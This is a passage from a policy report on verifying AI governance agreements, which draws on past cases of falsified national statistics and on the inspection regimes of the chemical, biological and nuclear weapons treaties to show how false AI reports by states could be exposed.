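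Satellite images also contain errors, and *Noisy Night Lights Data* examines how these affect research on developing countries. They make the link between light and GDP look weaker than it is. If the images were less accurate for democracies, perhaps because older sensors could not distinguish levels of brightness in rich cities, this could account for part of the difference between democracies and autocracies. It is harder to see why sensor errors would grow before elections in autocracies. Martinez has good evidence that exaggeration happens, but I would not rely on the exact figure of 35%.

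### China's fish catches

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) compiles the world's fishery statistics, largely from national reports. China's reported catches rose steeply from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. Watson, Pang and Pauly (2001), in *The Marine Fisheries of China*, argue that much of this increase never happened. Local officials collected the figures and had career reasons to report growth.

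To test this, Watson divided the sea into a grid and built a statistical model that predicted the catch in each cell from conditions such as depth and the growth of marine plants. The model worked reasonably well for most of the world, but it predicted far smaller catches near China than the country reported. Science News' *Fishy data hid decline in global catch* reports that the estimated 1999 catch in China's exclusive zone was barely half the official figure. The official figures had made the world's catch seem fairly stable, but the corrected figures suggested that, leaving out Peru's large and erratic anchoveta catch, it had probably been falling since 1988.

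FAO's *Fishery Statistics*, a reply to the research, accepted that the model pointed to a likely problem but stressed how many assumptions the model needed. FAO had already found a discrepancy about six years earlier by another method. It calculated Chinese fish consumption from production and trade figures and compared the result with what households said they ate. The calculated consumption was growing faster than the consumption households reported.

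Some of that difference arose innocently, because fish farms used large amounts of the catch as feed and the statistics wrongly counted those fish as human food. But Chinese production figures had been exaggerated before. The country's first agricultural census, in 1997, had led to a cut of about 25% in its figures for meat production.

The Chinese government publicly defended its numbers. The head of its fisheries bureau called them "basically correct", but another official told Newsweek (2002) that there was not enough money for surveys and that fishermen might report a catch "based on a feeling". FAO can replace a country's figures with its own estimates when the country won't cooperate. It reported "strong denial and political opposition" from China's agriculture ministry and said it had failed to get any corrections. It began to present many of its analyses separately for China and the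 rest of the world.

By contrast, China may have understated its overseas catch. Pauly later led a study, covered in SeafoodSource's *China underreporting overseas fishing catch*, which argued that China's overseas fleet caught far more than the 368,000 tons a year China reported for 2000–2011. A country can therefore exaggerate one figure and understate another, depending on who gains from each.

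### Lies, poor data and unclear definitions

Soviet whaling is the clearest case of deliberate falsification, because researchers have both the secret records and the false reports. Greece is the next clearest, although forecasting errors and accounting problems also contributed to its revisions. Unreported production of CFC-11 is well established, but the air measurements don't show who knew about it. The *Doing Business* investigators documented improper changes, but Georgieva disputes their account of her part in them.

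The errors in the Chinese catch figures probably come from both exaggeration by local officials and a lack of proper surveys, and their size remains uncertain. The GDP case is the most open to dispute because the evidence is a statistical pattern, with no confession or second set of accounts to support it.

Unclear definitions make it harder to tell these causes apart, because a government can choose the reading that suits it and later call the result a technical disagreement. The direction of the errors is one useful test. Careless reporting should produce some mistakes that help the reporting country and some that hurt it, so a long run of helpful mistakes suggests a motive. The test is imperfect, as the extra fin whales in the Soviet returns show, but reviewers could apply it to AI reports without seeing any secrets. For example, they could check whether a state's corrections to its past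 compute figures nearly always went upwards.

The six cases are also a biased sample because they include only frauds that were discovered. Soviet whaling might still look like a minor scandal if the Soviet Union had survived and the biologists had thrown away their papers. The cases therefore do not show that false reports usually come to light, or that a field with no known scandals has honest reporting.

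### What could expose a false AI report

The routes that worked in these cases have counterparts in AI, but they cover some claims much better than others:

| Source of evidence | Training runs | Capabilities | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical signals | Power use, heat and construction at data centres | None | None |
| Insiders and archives | Engineers, computer logs | Testers, evaluation results | Security staff, monitoring records |
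| Other people's records | Chip sales, electricity bills, cloud contracts | Customers' logs, if the model is available | Customers' logs, reports of misuse |

Claims about training runs are the easiest for outsiders to challenge, because a large data centre needs a great deal of electricity and its buildings and cooling equipment are hard to hide from satellites. Like the air samples in the CFC-11 case, power use can reveal that something is missing from a report but not what it is, because it can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

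Reviewers could check a country's report against chip sales, much like FAO's comparison of fish supply with fish eaten. Suppose exporters' records show that Norland, the fictional state from earlier sections, bought 400,000 advanced chips, but its report mentions only a training run on 100,000. Reviewers could ask where the others are and how they have been used. The exporting country would have little reason to help Norland hide them. However, smuggled chips, chips made in Norland and computing power rented abroad would not appear in the exporters' records.

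Safeguards leave no physical trace, but outsiders can test them by trying a released model. This is the closest AI equivalent to sampling the air, except that the developer can close a tester's account. Customers' logs could also show whether a filter had been off for a week or had let through requests it should have blocked. The most important logs would be the hardest to get, because a customer who had obtained dangerous help would be unlikely to hand them over.

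Norland's claim that none of its models passes the biological-weapons threshold is the hardest for outsiders to check. If a developer keeps a capable model for internal use, no customers or members of the public can use it, and the electricity bill is the same whatever the model can do. Only insiders or the developer's own test results could reveal that the claim was false, and if nobody ran the tests, even the insiders might not know.

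An AI agreement that depends on insiders would have to make it safe for them to speak. The Soviet biologists would have broken the law by revealing their records at the time, and the *Doing Business* staff feared retaliation. Employees of AI developers would need a direct way to contact reviewers, protection from dismissal, and an exemption from confidentiality agreements. Developers should also have to keep training logs and test results for a fixed number of years so that later investigators can examine them.

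Even then, false reporting could be exposed too late. Researchers reported the rise in CFC-11 emissions about six years after it began, and the whaling fraud lasted for decades. A frontier model may be out of date in a year or two. Late exposure could still deter a government that expects to make further pledges, but it would not help other states respond to the model in question.

Reviewers also need to be able to act on a suspicion before they can prove it. The whaling experts quietly dropped the strange Soviet data, and the hunting continued. Eurostat's public reservation is a better model. If chip records suggested that Norland had a large undeclared data centre, reviewers could state that they were unable to confirm Norland's claim about its largest training run, and give the reason in general terms. Other governments would then know which claim to doubt, and reviewers would not have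 to accuse Norland of lying or publish any firm's secrets.

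## Chemical and biological weapons treaties: one with inspectors, one without

Insiders or outside measurements exposed most of the frauds in the previous section, because nobody had the right to enter a site and look. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives international inspectors that right. Its 193 parties have agreed not to make or keep chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks whether they comply. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans weapons made from germs and toxins but has no inspectors. Both treaties affect industries where an ordinary factory could make a weapon and the owner has trade secrets to protect, so comparing them shows what inspection adds to self-reporting.

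### What chemical plants declare

Every year, governments collect figures from chemical plants on their territory and send them to the OPCW. The rules sort chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. A fourth group covers plants that make other organic chemicals in large amounts, because their equipment could also make toxic ones. The OPCW (2025) gives these figures for 2024:

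| Type of plant | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: chemicals with little use except as weapons | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2: chemicals with limited commercial use | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in large quantities | 374 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 |

Inspectors concentrate on the most dangerous chemicals. At the 2024 rate, they would need more than 30 years to visit every plant in the last group once. The total of 200 inspections was still below the 241 a year the OPCW carried out before the COVID-19 pandemic.

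The OPCW also compares what exporting and importing countries declare, which could reveal a missing shipment. But of the 807 transfers large enough to require a declaration, 567, or about 70%, showed discrepancies. Many probably have innocent causes, such as a cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January, but a real diversion would be hard to notice among so many mismatches. An AI agreement that relied on records of chip sales could easily have the same problem.

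Governments don't always apply the declaration rules in the same way either. OPCW's *Final Report of SAB TWG on Verification*, written by a group of scientific advisers, found inconsistencies in how governments declared plants in the fourth group. It suggested that OPCW staff visit the national offices that compile the declarations to see how they collect their data.

### An inspection at a chemical plant

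The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for firms, describes how a British plant is inspected. A plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals gets at least 48 hours' notice. Two to four inspectors usually come, accompanied by British officials, and can stay for up to 96 hours. After the managers brief them, the inspectors choose which areas to see, normally including production lines, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment. They may also ask to see disused buildings and the first-aid room, where unusual medicines could point to unusual chemicals.

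The firm can protect secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty through managed access, which means that it may limit what inspectors see as long as it answers their question about compliance in another way. Staff can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let only some of the inspectors into a sensitive area. They can also offer random selective access, in which the inspectors choose, say, one filing cabinet out of twenty and see only that one. Suppose a firm has covered a new type of reactor. It might lift part of the cover, or let an inspector look in from the doorway, to show that the reactor is not making a nerve agent. The guide advises firms to use these methods sparingly because routine use makes inspectors suspicious. (Nuclear inspectors use managed access too.)

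The inspectors then check the plant's records for up to three past years against its declaration. The main test is a mass balance:

opening stock + production + purchases = use + sales + losses + closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 5 tonnes of a chemical and makes 100. It uses 60, sells 38 and loses 2 as waste, so it should have 5 tonnes left. If the warehouse holds only 1 tonne, the plant has to explain the other 4. A manager could forge a sales record, but to be convincing it would have to match the invoices, delivery notes and production logs. Inspectors look at batch records and daily inventories to test whether the recording system is reliable, according to an OPCW list of the documents they request.

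Inspectors can also ask for samples. The plant's staff take them while the inspectors watch, and the inspectors normally analyse them on site. Their instrument separates a mixture and identifies each chemical in it, which could reveal a firm's recipe. The host can therefore limit the analysis to checking whether listed chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present. The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis* describes a "restricted" mode in which the inspectors do not compare their results with general libraries of chemicals. Samples go to an outside laboratory only as a last resort and only if the British government agrees.

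The inspectors take little else out of the plant. They write a preliminary report within 24 hours, limited to facts relevant to the treaty, and the firm can ask them to correct errors or remove sensitive details. British officials check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives and are not taking documents without the plant's consent.

After a typical inspection, a declaration counts as "documented" in the terms used earlier in this report. No part of it counts as "measured" unless inspectors take samples, which they did in six of the 200 inspections in 2024 and in none in 2021 or 2022.

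The most serious result is an "uncertainty", which inspectors can record if the plant lacks adequate records or has not given them enough access to rule out banned production. Excessive secrecy can therefore give all the treaty's members reason to doubt the host country. A country that refuses to show a confidential figure to Paris Agreement reviewers faces no such consequence. In 2024, inspectors recorded no uncertainties, but they found 11 issues that needed further attention and recommended more information in 108 declarations. Those results suggest that the operators of declared plants are mostly honest, if sometimes careless, but they are weak evidence about undeclared plants.

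### How the OPCW protects what inspectors learn

The treaty's secrecy rules are in its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. A government can designate any information it provides as confidential. The OPCW should ask only for what it needs, restrict access to staff who need to know, and where possible store data in a form that does not identify the plant. Photographs and plans that inspectors need only for a particular site can stay locked up there.

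Information is classified as "restricted", "protected" or "highly protected", depending partly on how much its release could harm a country or a firm. Even a country's name can be highly protected. Of the eight countries that have declared chemical weapons stockpiles, the OPCW still refers to one only as "a State Party", at that country's request. Outside observers widely believe it is South Korea.

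Inspectors may not pass what they learn to any government, including their own, even after they leave the job. They also sign secrecy agreements that last five years after their employment ends. The head of the OPCW can discipline an inspector who breaks the rules, and in serious cases can waive the inspector's legal immunity so that a court can hear the case. These are stronger deterrents than the ban on future reviewing that a Paris Agreement expert would face. But the OPCW accepts no liability for breaches by its staff, so a firm that lost a trade secret this way could not claim compensation from it.

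After a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in 2018, internal documents appeared online in which OPCW staff questioned the organisation's findings. An OPCW inquiry concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had breached the confidentiality rules. The inspectors believed that the published report had left out important doubts. In an AI review, a rule against leaking a firm's secrets can likewise stop reviewers from explaining why they disagree with the official conclusion. One remedy would be to let reviewers publish a short dissent without confidential details.

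### Inspections on demand

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. To deal with hidden ones, the treaty lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The host cannot refuse, but the OPCW's Executive Council of 41 member states can stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote.

Under the treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the host country learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. Within 12 hours of their arrival, it must start recording vehicles that leave the site, and the inspectors can later search those vehicles, subject to managed access. But the two sides may argue about the boundaries of the site, and the host has up to 108 hours (four and a half days) after the inspectors arrive to let them inside. It would be difficult to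 empty a chemical plant unnoticed in that time, but an AI developer could delete a training log in minutes, and monitoring vehicles would not reveal it. A similar rule for AI would therefore have to require firms to preserve records from the moment of the request.

Managed access is broader in these inspections because the site may be a military base. The host can take measures to protect national security, such as closing off part of the site, but it may not use them to hide a violation. If it restricts access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the concern in some other way.

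No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the UK guide, and the OPCW recorded no request in 2024. A government that requests one makes a public accusation, reveals something about its intelligence, and risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. The accused country might retaliate with its own request. The procedure may still deter some cheating, but because nobody has used it in almost 30 years, it is a weak guarantee that declarations are complete.

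### The gaps in Syria's declaration

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a nerve agent attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation destroyed the chemicals. The OPCW set up a special team to check the declaration, and over the next decade Syria amended it 20 times. The amendments added a production facility, four research facilities, six chemical warfare agents and a substantial number of munitions.

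The team raised 26 issues with Syria's declaration and had resolved only seven by the end of 2024. Separately, in 2018 inspectors at a research centre detected a chemical from a family that includes nerve agent ingredients. Six years later, Syria still had not explained it well enough for them to close the matter. Even with their own measurement, the inspectors couldn't tell whether the chemical came from an old programme, a continuing one or something innocent.

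The OPCW repeatedly told its members that Syria's declaration "still cannot be considered accurate and complete". In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights over its use of chemical weapons. Neither step uncovered the missing weapons. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025) describes 11 years of obstruction by the government of Bashar al-Assad.

The breakthrough came after Assad fled in December 2024 and the new government opened the country to inspectors. The OPCW had received information that more than 100 other sites may have been involved in the programme (United Nations, *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*). In May 2026, it announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets (Associated Press, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). In June, Syria added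 the munitions, a production facility and two storage facilities to its declaration, its foreign minister told reporters (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). The search continues, and the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that in early November an OPCW team had identified more equipment, probably connected with making or using chemical weapons.

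Inspectors in Syria correctly warned that the country's declaration was incomplete and kept a list of unanswered questions, which gave them a starting point when the government changed. But they couldn't make a hostile government show them what it had hidden.

### Biological returns that nobody reviews

The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the OPCW. Instead, its members have filed annual returns called confidence-building measures since 1987. They agreed to do so in 1986 "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", as quoted by CBW Events. The returns cover high-security laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and defence research, among other subjects. They are due on 15 April, but late ones are welcome. Governments last changed the forms in 2011, according to a speaker at a United Nations meeting.

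This is almost pure self-reporting. A small support unit in Geneva collects the returns, but nobody has the job of checking them. Only about half of the treaty's nearly 190 members have filed in recent years. Returns go online only if the country that wrote them consents. Probably more than half are closed to the public, though other member governments can read them. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, also point to doubts about the returns' accuracy and completeness, and to a shortage of analysis.

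Filing a return every year does little to settle a dispute. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China has done so since 1989 and that its returns cover defence research. But CBW Magazine (2025) describes a report alleging that the returns leave out work on biological agents with military uses. No reviewer can ask China for its records, so other governments have to choose between its account and its accusers'. They can complain to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto.

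The Soviet Union had already shown that a country would face few consequences for filing a false return. It signed the convention in 1972 and soon afterwards began to greatly expand its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. When the annual returns began in 1987, the Soviet Union took part but presented its work as peaceful or defensive, so readers could learn the names of some laboratories but not what they were for.

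Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it, and Russia stated in that year's return that offensive work had continued until March 1992. It denied having stockpiled weapons. The United States and Britain thought the account incomplete and negotiated visits to Russian sites, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s without giving them access to the main military laboratories. Moscow could have disclosed the programme in earlier annual returns, but did so only after a defector had described it and the government had changed.

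### Why the inspection plan failed in 2001

In 1995, governments began negotiating a protocol, or additional treaty, to give the biological convention a verification system. By 2001, the draft included a new organisation, compulsory declarations, visits to randomly chosen declared sites, and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft that July, which ended the talks because the negotiators worked by consensus.

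American officials argued that visits would expose trade secrets and defence research without catching cheats. Cheating is harder to detect in biology than in chemistry. Chemicals do not multiply, so inspectors can find out whether any are missing by comparing the amount that entered a plant with the amount that left or remains. But a tiny vial of bacteria can grow into a large stock in days. A factory can also use the same steel tanks for a vaccine and a weapon, and sterilise them before inspectors arrive. An inspector who learned which strain a company used and how the company grew it might leave with the results of years of research. The main American drug industry association therefore opposed routine visits, although it was more open to investigations when there was good evidence of a violation.

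Supporters replied that firms could use managed access, as chemical companies already did, and that drug regulators regularly inspected their plants anyway. They also argued that visits would be useful even if inspectors never caught a violation in progress, because a government that could no longer safely use its declared plants for weapons would have to build secret ones, which would cost more and create more chances of discovery.

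Several governments ran trial inspections in the 1990s. Canada and the Netherlands held one at a large vaccine plant, Britain held others at pharmaceutical sites, and Brazil and Britain ran a joint practice visit. They generally concluded that hosts could protect commercial secrets while still letting visitors learn whether the equipment, staff and safety measures fitted the site's stated purpose. The trials are fairly good evidence that secrets can be protected, because real companies had secrets at stake, but weaker evidence that inspectors would detect a weapons programme, because the hosts were cooperative and were not trying to hide one.

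Iraq provides better evidence about detection. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq denied having made biological weapons, but suppliers' records showed that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, in 1988 alone. Its hospitals needed a tiny fraction of that, and inspectors could not account for about 17 tonnes. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, but admitted putting them into weapons only after a senior official defected that August. Inspectors can therefore catch a biological programme, but UNSCOM had years to work and far greater powers than the protocol would have given inspectors.

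In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory from commercial equipment to test whether such a plant could be detected. The experiment supported the American argument that a hidden plant could be hard to find. It also suggested another reason for the United States to resist visits, since critics complained that it had left this kind of work out of its annual returns.

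On balance, the trials answered the American objection about trade secrets better than the one about detection. Visits would probably have made declarations more reliable, but inspectors would have struggled to find a small, well-hidden programme.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, but governments continue to discuss verification. In 2022, they set up a working group with a mandate that includes compliance, verification and "possible legally binding measures", as quoted by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. The group had a draft final report by October 2025, but it was due to meet for the ninth time in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby, writing in CBW Magazine, think a stronger treaty is unlikely in the near term, but argue that any future attempt should include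 declarations, visits and inspections like those in the chemical weapons treaty.

### When reviewers spy, or others spy on them

UNSCOM's work in Iraq is also the best-known case of inspectors serving as cover for espionage. Governments lent the commission most of its experts, and it needed intelligence from governments to find hidden sites. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to listen in on Iraqi communications, partly through equipment hidden in the commission's remote camera system. Anonymous officials confirmed parts of the story. UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, denied that he had let any country use the commission for spying.

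For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, often as an excuse to obstruct them, and the reports made the accusation much more believable. The inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for four years. The UN replaced UNSCOM with a body that employed its own staff. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that his inspectors would not supply any in return.

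An AI review would tempt spies at least as much, since the same visit could help a government check a rival's pledge and copy its technology. The chemical treaty reduces the risk by letting countries reject individual inspectors in advance and keeping citizens of both the accusing and the accused country off challenge inspection teams. A similar nationality rule for AI would exclude American experts from an inspection that the United States requested in China, which would worsen the shortage of qualified reviewers.

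Outsiders can target the reviewers too. In April 2018, Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence agents in The Hague. Their hired car, parked at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters, had equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks in the boot. The OPCW was then working on the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and investigating the attack in Douma. The Netherlands expelled the men and, that October, published the evidence. Russia denied that they had been spying.

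Dutch officials said the agents also planned to travel to a Swiss laboratory that analysed samples for the OPCW. A review body therefore has to protect its contractors as well as its own offices. The safest protection is to hold less information. If inspectors leave sensitive records at the plant and take away only their conclusions, a thief who breaks into headquarters will find much less to steal. But later reviewers can't recheck the evidence unless the plant has kept it.

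## How nuclear inspectors check declarations without taking trade secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) routinely takes its own measurements, which chemical weapons inspectors do only occasionally and Paris Agreement reviewers never do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The nuclear field calls these checks "safeguards", which are unrelated to the safeguards on an AI model.

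The basic rules are in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), a model agreement known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Each country declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it, and inspectors check those accounts. Some of the plants they visit contain valuable secrets, such as the design of centrifuges that enrich uranium.

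### Balancing the books

The main method is material accountancy, a stricter version of the mass balance that inspectors use at chemical plants. Operators divide a plant into areas and measure everything that enters or leaves each one. At least once a year they also stop to measure what is there. Inspectors then check the balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

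With perfect measurements and no losses, the answer would always be zero. Real measurements have errors, so INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to state the limits of accuracy along with the result. In a large plant these limits are wide. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about what Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate, a 1% error in the balance is 80 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb, so the error equals ten bombs' worth.

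If 80 kg is one standard deviation, inspectors who want no more than a 5% chance of accusing an honest plant can raise the alarm only when at least about 132 kg is missing from the books. A thief who took 8 kg over the year would trigger that alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for an honest operator. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting the theft only if the thief took about 263 kg.

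Large shortfalls can also have innocent causes. In 2003, Japan disclosed that its older Tokai plant was short 206 kg of plutonium, about 3% of what it had handled over 25 years of operation. The government later attributed most of the gap to plutonium in waste and to overestimates of how much the spent fuel had contained.

### Seals, cameras and design checks

Inspectors therefore need other ways to find out whether anything has left the plant. After measuring a container's contents, they can close it with a seal that shows signs of tampering. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they normally don't need to measure the contents again. Cameras record storage ponds and doorways between visits. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras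 and collected nearly 1,000 samples in 2025.

Inspectors also check a plant's design, because meters on the known pipes will miss material that moves through a pipe nobody mentioned. Operators must submit the layout of a new plant before nuclear material arrives, and inspectors can compare the drawings with the building. In November 2026, CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that Iran had not let inspectors visit an enrichment plant or see its design plans. Even if Iran later gives inspectors accurate figures for the plant's known entrances and exits, they will need to check that there are no others.

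All this takes a lot of time. The model agreement caps routine inspection at a plutonium plant at 30 person-days a year times the square root of the kilograms of plutonium it handles. For the 8,000 kg plant, that comes to about 2,700 person-days a year, enough for seven inspectors to be there every day. By comparison, an inspection at a chemical plant lasts a few days.

Some of the same tools also protect secrets. If one stage of a process is commercially sensitive, the country can ask for a separate accounting area around it. Inspectors then measure what goes in and out without having to study the equipment inside. A country can also keep its most sensitive drawings on its own premises, as long as inspectors can return to look at them.

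Enrichment plants were harder to inspect, because an operator could rearrange the centrifuges to make uranium for weapons, and only somebody inside the hall could see the change. In the early 1980s, the countries with centrifuge technology agreed that inspectors could enter the halls at short notice a limited number of times a year, following agreed routes. This let inspectors check whether the pipework had changed without learning how the centrifuges were made. The most damaging known leak of centrifuge designs happened in the 1970s, when the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan copied them while working for a Dutch subcontractor. An AI developer's own staff and suppliers probably pose at least as great a risk to its secrets as foreign reviewers do.

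### What the agency may reveal

INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" and other confidential information. The agency may not pass what it learns to any government, company or individual, with narrow exceptions for staff who need the information and for the 35-country Board of Governors. It can publish summaries of the material it monitors only if the Board decides to and the countries directly concerned agree.

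A country can also refuse particular inspectors. The agency sends each candidate's name, nationality and qualifications, and the country has 30 days to reply. The country can withdraw consent later without giving a reason. This right protects against spies, but a government can use it to remove the inspectors who know its programme best. In September 2023, Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced enrichment specialists. The Board can consider repeated refusals that obstruct inspections, but the agreement sets no automatic penalty.

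The IAEA reports its findings to its Board every year, and most of the report stays confidential. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2015* (2016) is marked "Restricted Distribution" on its cover, where the agency asks the Board to release only the opening statement, its background and a summary. The opening statement gives a one-sentence conclusion for each group of countries. The restricted part has tables of each country's nuclear material, the inspections it received and the reports it submitted.

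The short conclusions can leave out important details. In 2015, the agency concluded that all nuclear material in Ukraine had remained in peaceful use. A footnote in the restricted part records that inspectors had not carried out a planned check at a research reactor in Sevastopol, in Crimea, which Russia had seized the year before. The agency explained that its other evidence about Ukraine gave no cause for concern. That judgment may well have been sound, but an outsider needs to know about the missed check to assess it.

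The restrictions don't always prevent leaks. The full 2015 report is now on a public website, and Reuters saw the agency's confidential report on the Iranian enrichment plant the day it came out. Both leaks mainly revealed findings about countries, rather than designs a competitor could copy. AI reviewers should assume that governments will leak conclusions when it suits them, and should keep technical details out of any document that many governments receive.

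### What the "broader conclusion" requires

The agency's strongest finding, known as the broader conclusion, covers completeness as well as correctness. It states that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, including any that the country might not have declared. Before the 1990s, inspectors concentrated on declared material. They had been visiting declared sites in Iraq for years when the 1991 Gulf War exposed a large secret programme. In response, the Board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. (Hosts may use managed access during these visits.)

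A country can receive the broader conclusion only if it has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement, based on INFCIRC/153, and an Additional Protocol in force. The agency compares the country's declarations with everything else it knows about the country, including satellite images and trade data. It visits further sites where necessary and must resolve every discrepancy it finds. If it sees no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, it can draw the broader conclusion. The country can then receive fewer routine inspections, which gives it a reason to cooperate.

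The finding is based on the agency seeing no warning signs, so its value depends on how thoroughly the agency looked. The agency can also take many years to reach it. Panama's protocol took effect in December 2001, but the agency had not drawn the broader conclusion by the end of 2015.

Elbalad, an Arabic-language news site, reported the latest results, which cover 2025. The agency applied safeguards in 190 countries, of which 182 had comprehensive agreements. Leaving aside Iran, those countries fell into four groups:

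| Group | Countries | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
| Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| No Additional Protocol | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Outdated agreement for countries with little nuclear material | 11 | None |

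The countries in the last group have an old form of agreement that suspends most of the normal checks. In 2025, 20 years after the Board revised that form, the IAEA told its members that it could no longer draw a conclusion for these countries.

The broader conclusion has become more common only because more countries have signed the protocol. It covered 67 of 121 eligible countries in 2015 and 75 of 138 in 2025, about 55% both times. Countries can also lose the conclusion. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the agency again could not draw it for Ukraine, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some of the material.

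Iran is the most serious case. It stopped normal cooperation after attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025. In January 2026, the agency warned that without declarations and access it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use (IAEA, 2026). Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats left no legal justification for normal inspections. The unverified material includes 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to a joint statement in the UK Government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026). The agency's past measurements of Iran's stock can't show where that uranium is now.

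### North Korea's plutonium in 1992

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The next month, the country declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, in March 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. It said the fuel came from damaged rods in its small reactor at Yongbyon. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces inside the plant to pick up tiny particles.

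Inspectors could date the particles by how much americium-241 had built up in them. Reactor plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, so any found later has formed since then. After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241, and after three years there are about 16. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the samples should have given roughly the same date, but they indicated at least three rounds of work, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

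The waste didn't fit the declaration either. Separation always leaves some plutonium in the waste, which should have the same mixture of isotopes as the plutonium that came out. In North Korea the two mixtures were different, so the country had probably separated other plutonium that it had not shown to the inspectors.

Inspectors could not determine from the samples how much plutonium North Korea had produced, because the same traces could have come from a few grams or several kilograms. American intelligence agencies thought there might be enough for one or two bombs. To narrow the range, inspectors wanted to examine two sites where satellite images suggested that North Korea had hidden waste. The government said these were military sites and refused.

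In February 1993, the IAEA requested a special inspection in North Korea, which INFCIRC/153 allows when a country's information is inadequate. But inspectors cannot force their way in, and a dispute over access goes to the Board. In March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994, it unloaded the reactor's fuel without letting inspectors select and set aside the rods they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history. The IAEA says it has not been able to carry out all the necessary checks there since then, and has carried out none since April 2009.

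Inspectors disproved North Korea's official declaration within months, without a defector or a change of government. This was much faster than in the whaling or Syrian cases. It was possible because they could take samples and North Korea apparently did not realise how much inspectors could learn from them. The inspectors never got the cooperation they needed to find the rest of the plutonium.

### Devices that answer yes or no

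Inspectors sometimes need to confirm something about an object they aren't allowed to see. In 1996, the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the agency could monitor plutonium from dismantled nuclear weapons. The plutonium's exact shape, mass and composition were secret, and the two countries had promised not to help others learn how to build nuclear weapons, so the agency's multinational staff could not look at the measurements.

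The solution was an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object but displays only whether it passes an agreed test. The object stays in a closed container. Detectors record its neutrons and gamma rays, and a computer inside a shielded box calculates whether it contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether the amount exceeds an agreed minimum. The inspectors see a green or red light for each question. If anyone opens the box during a measurement, the device shuts down and erases its data.

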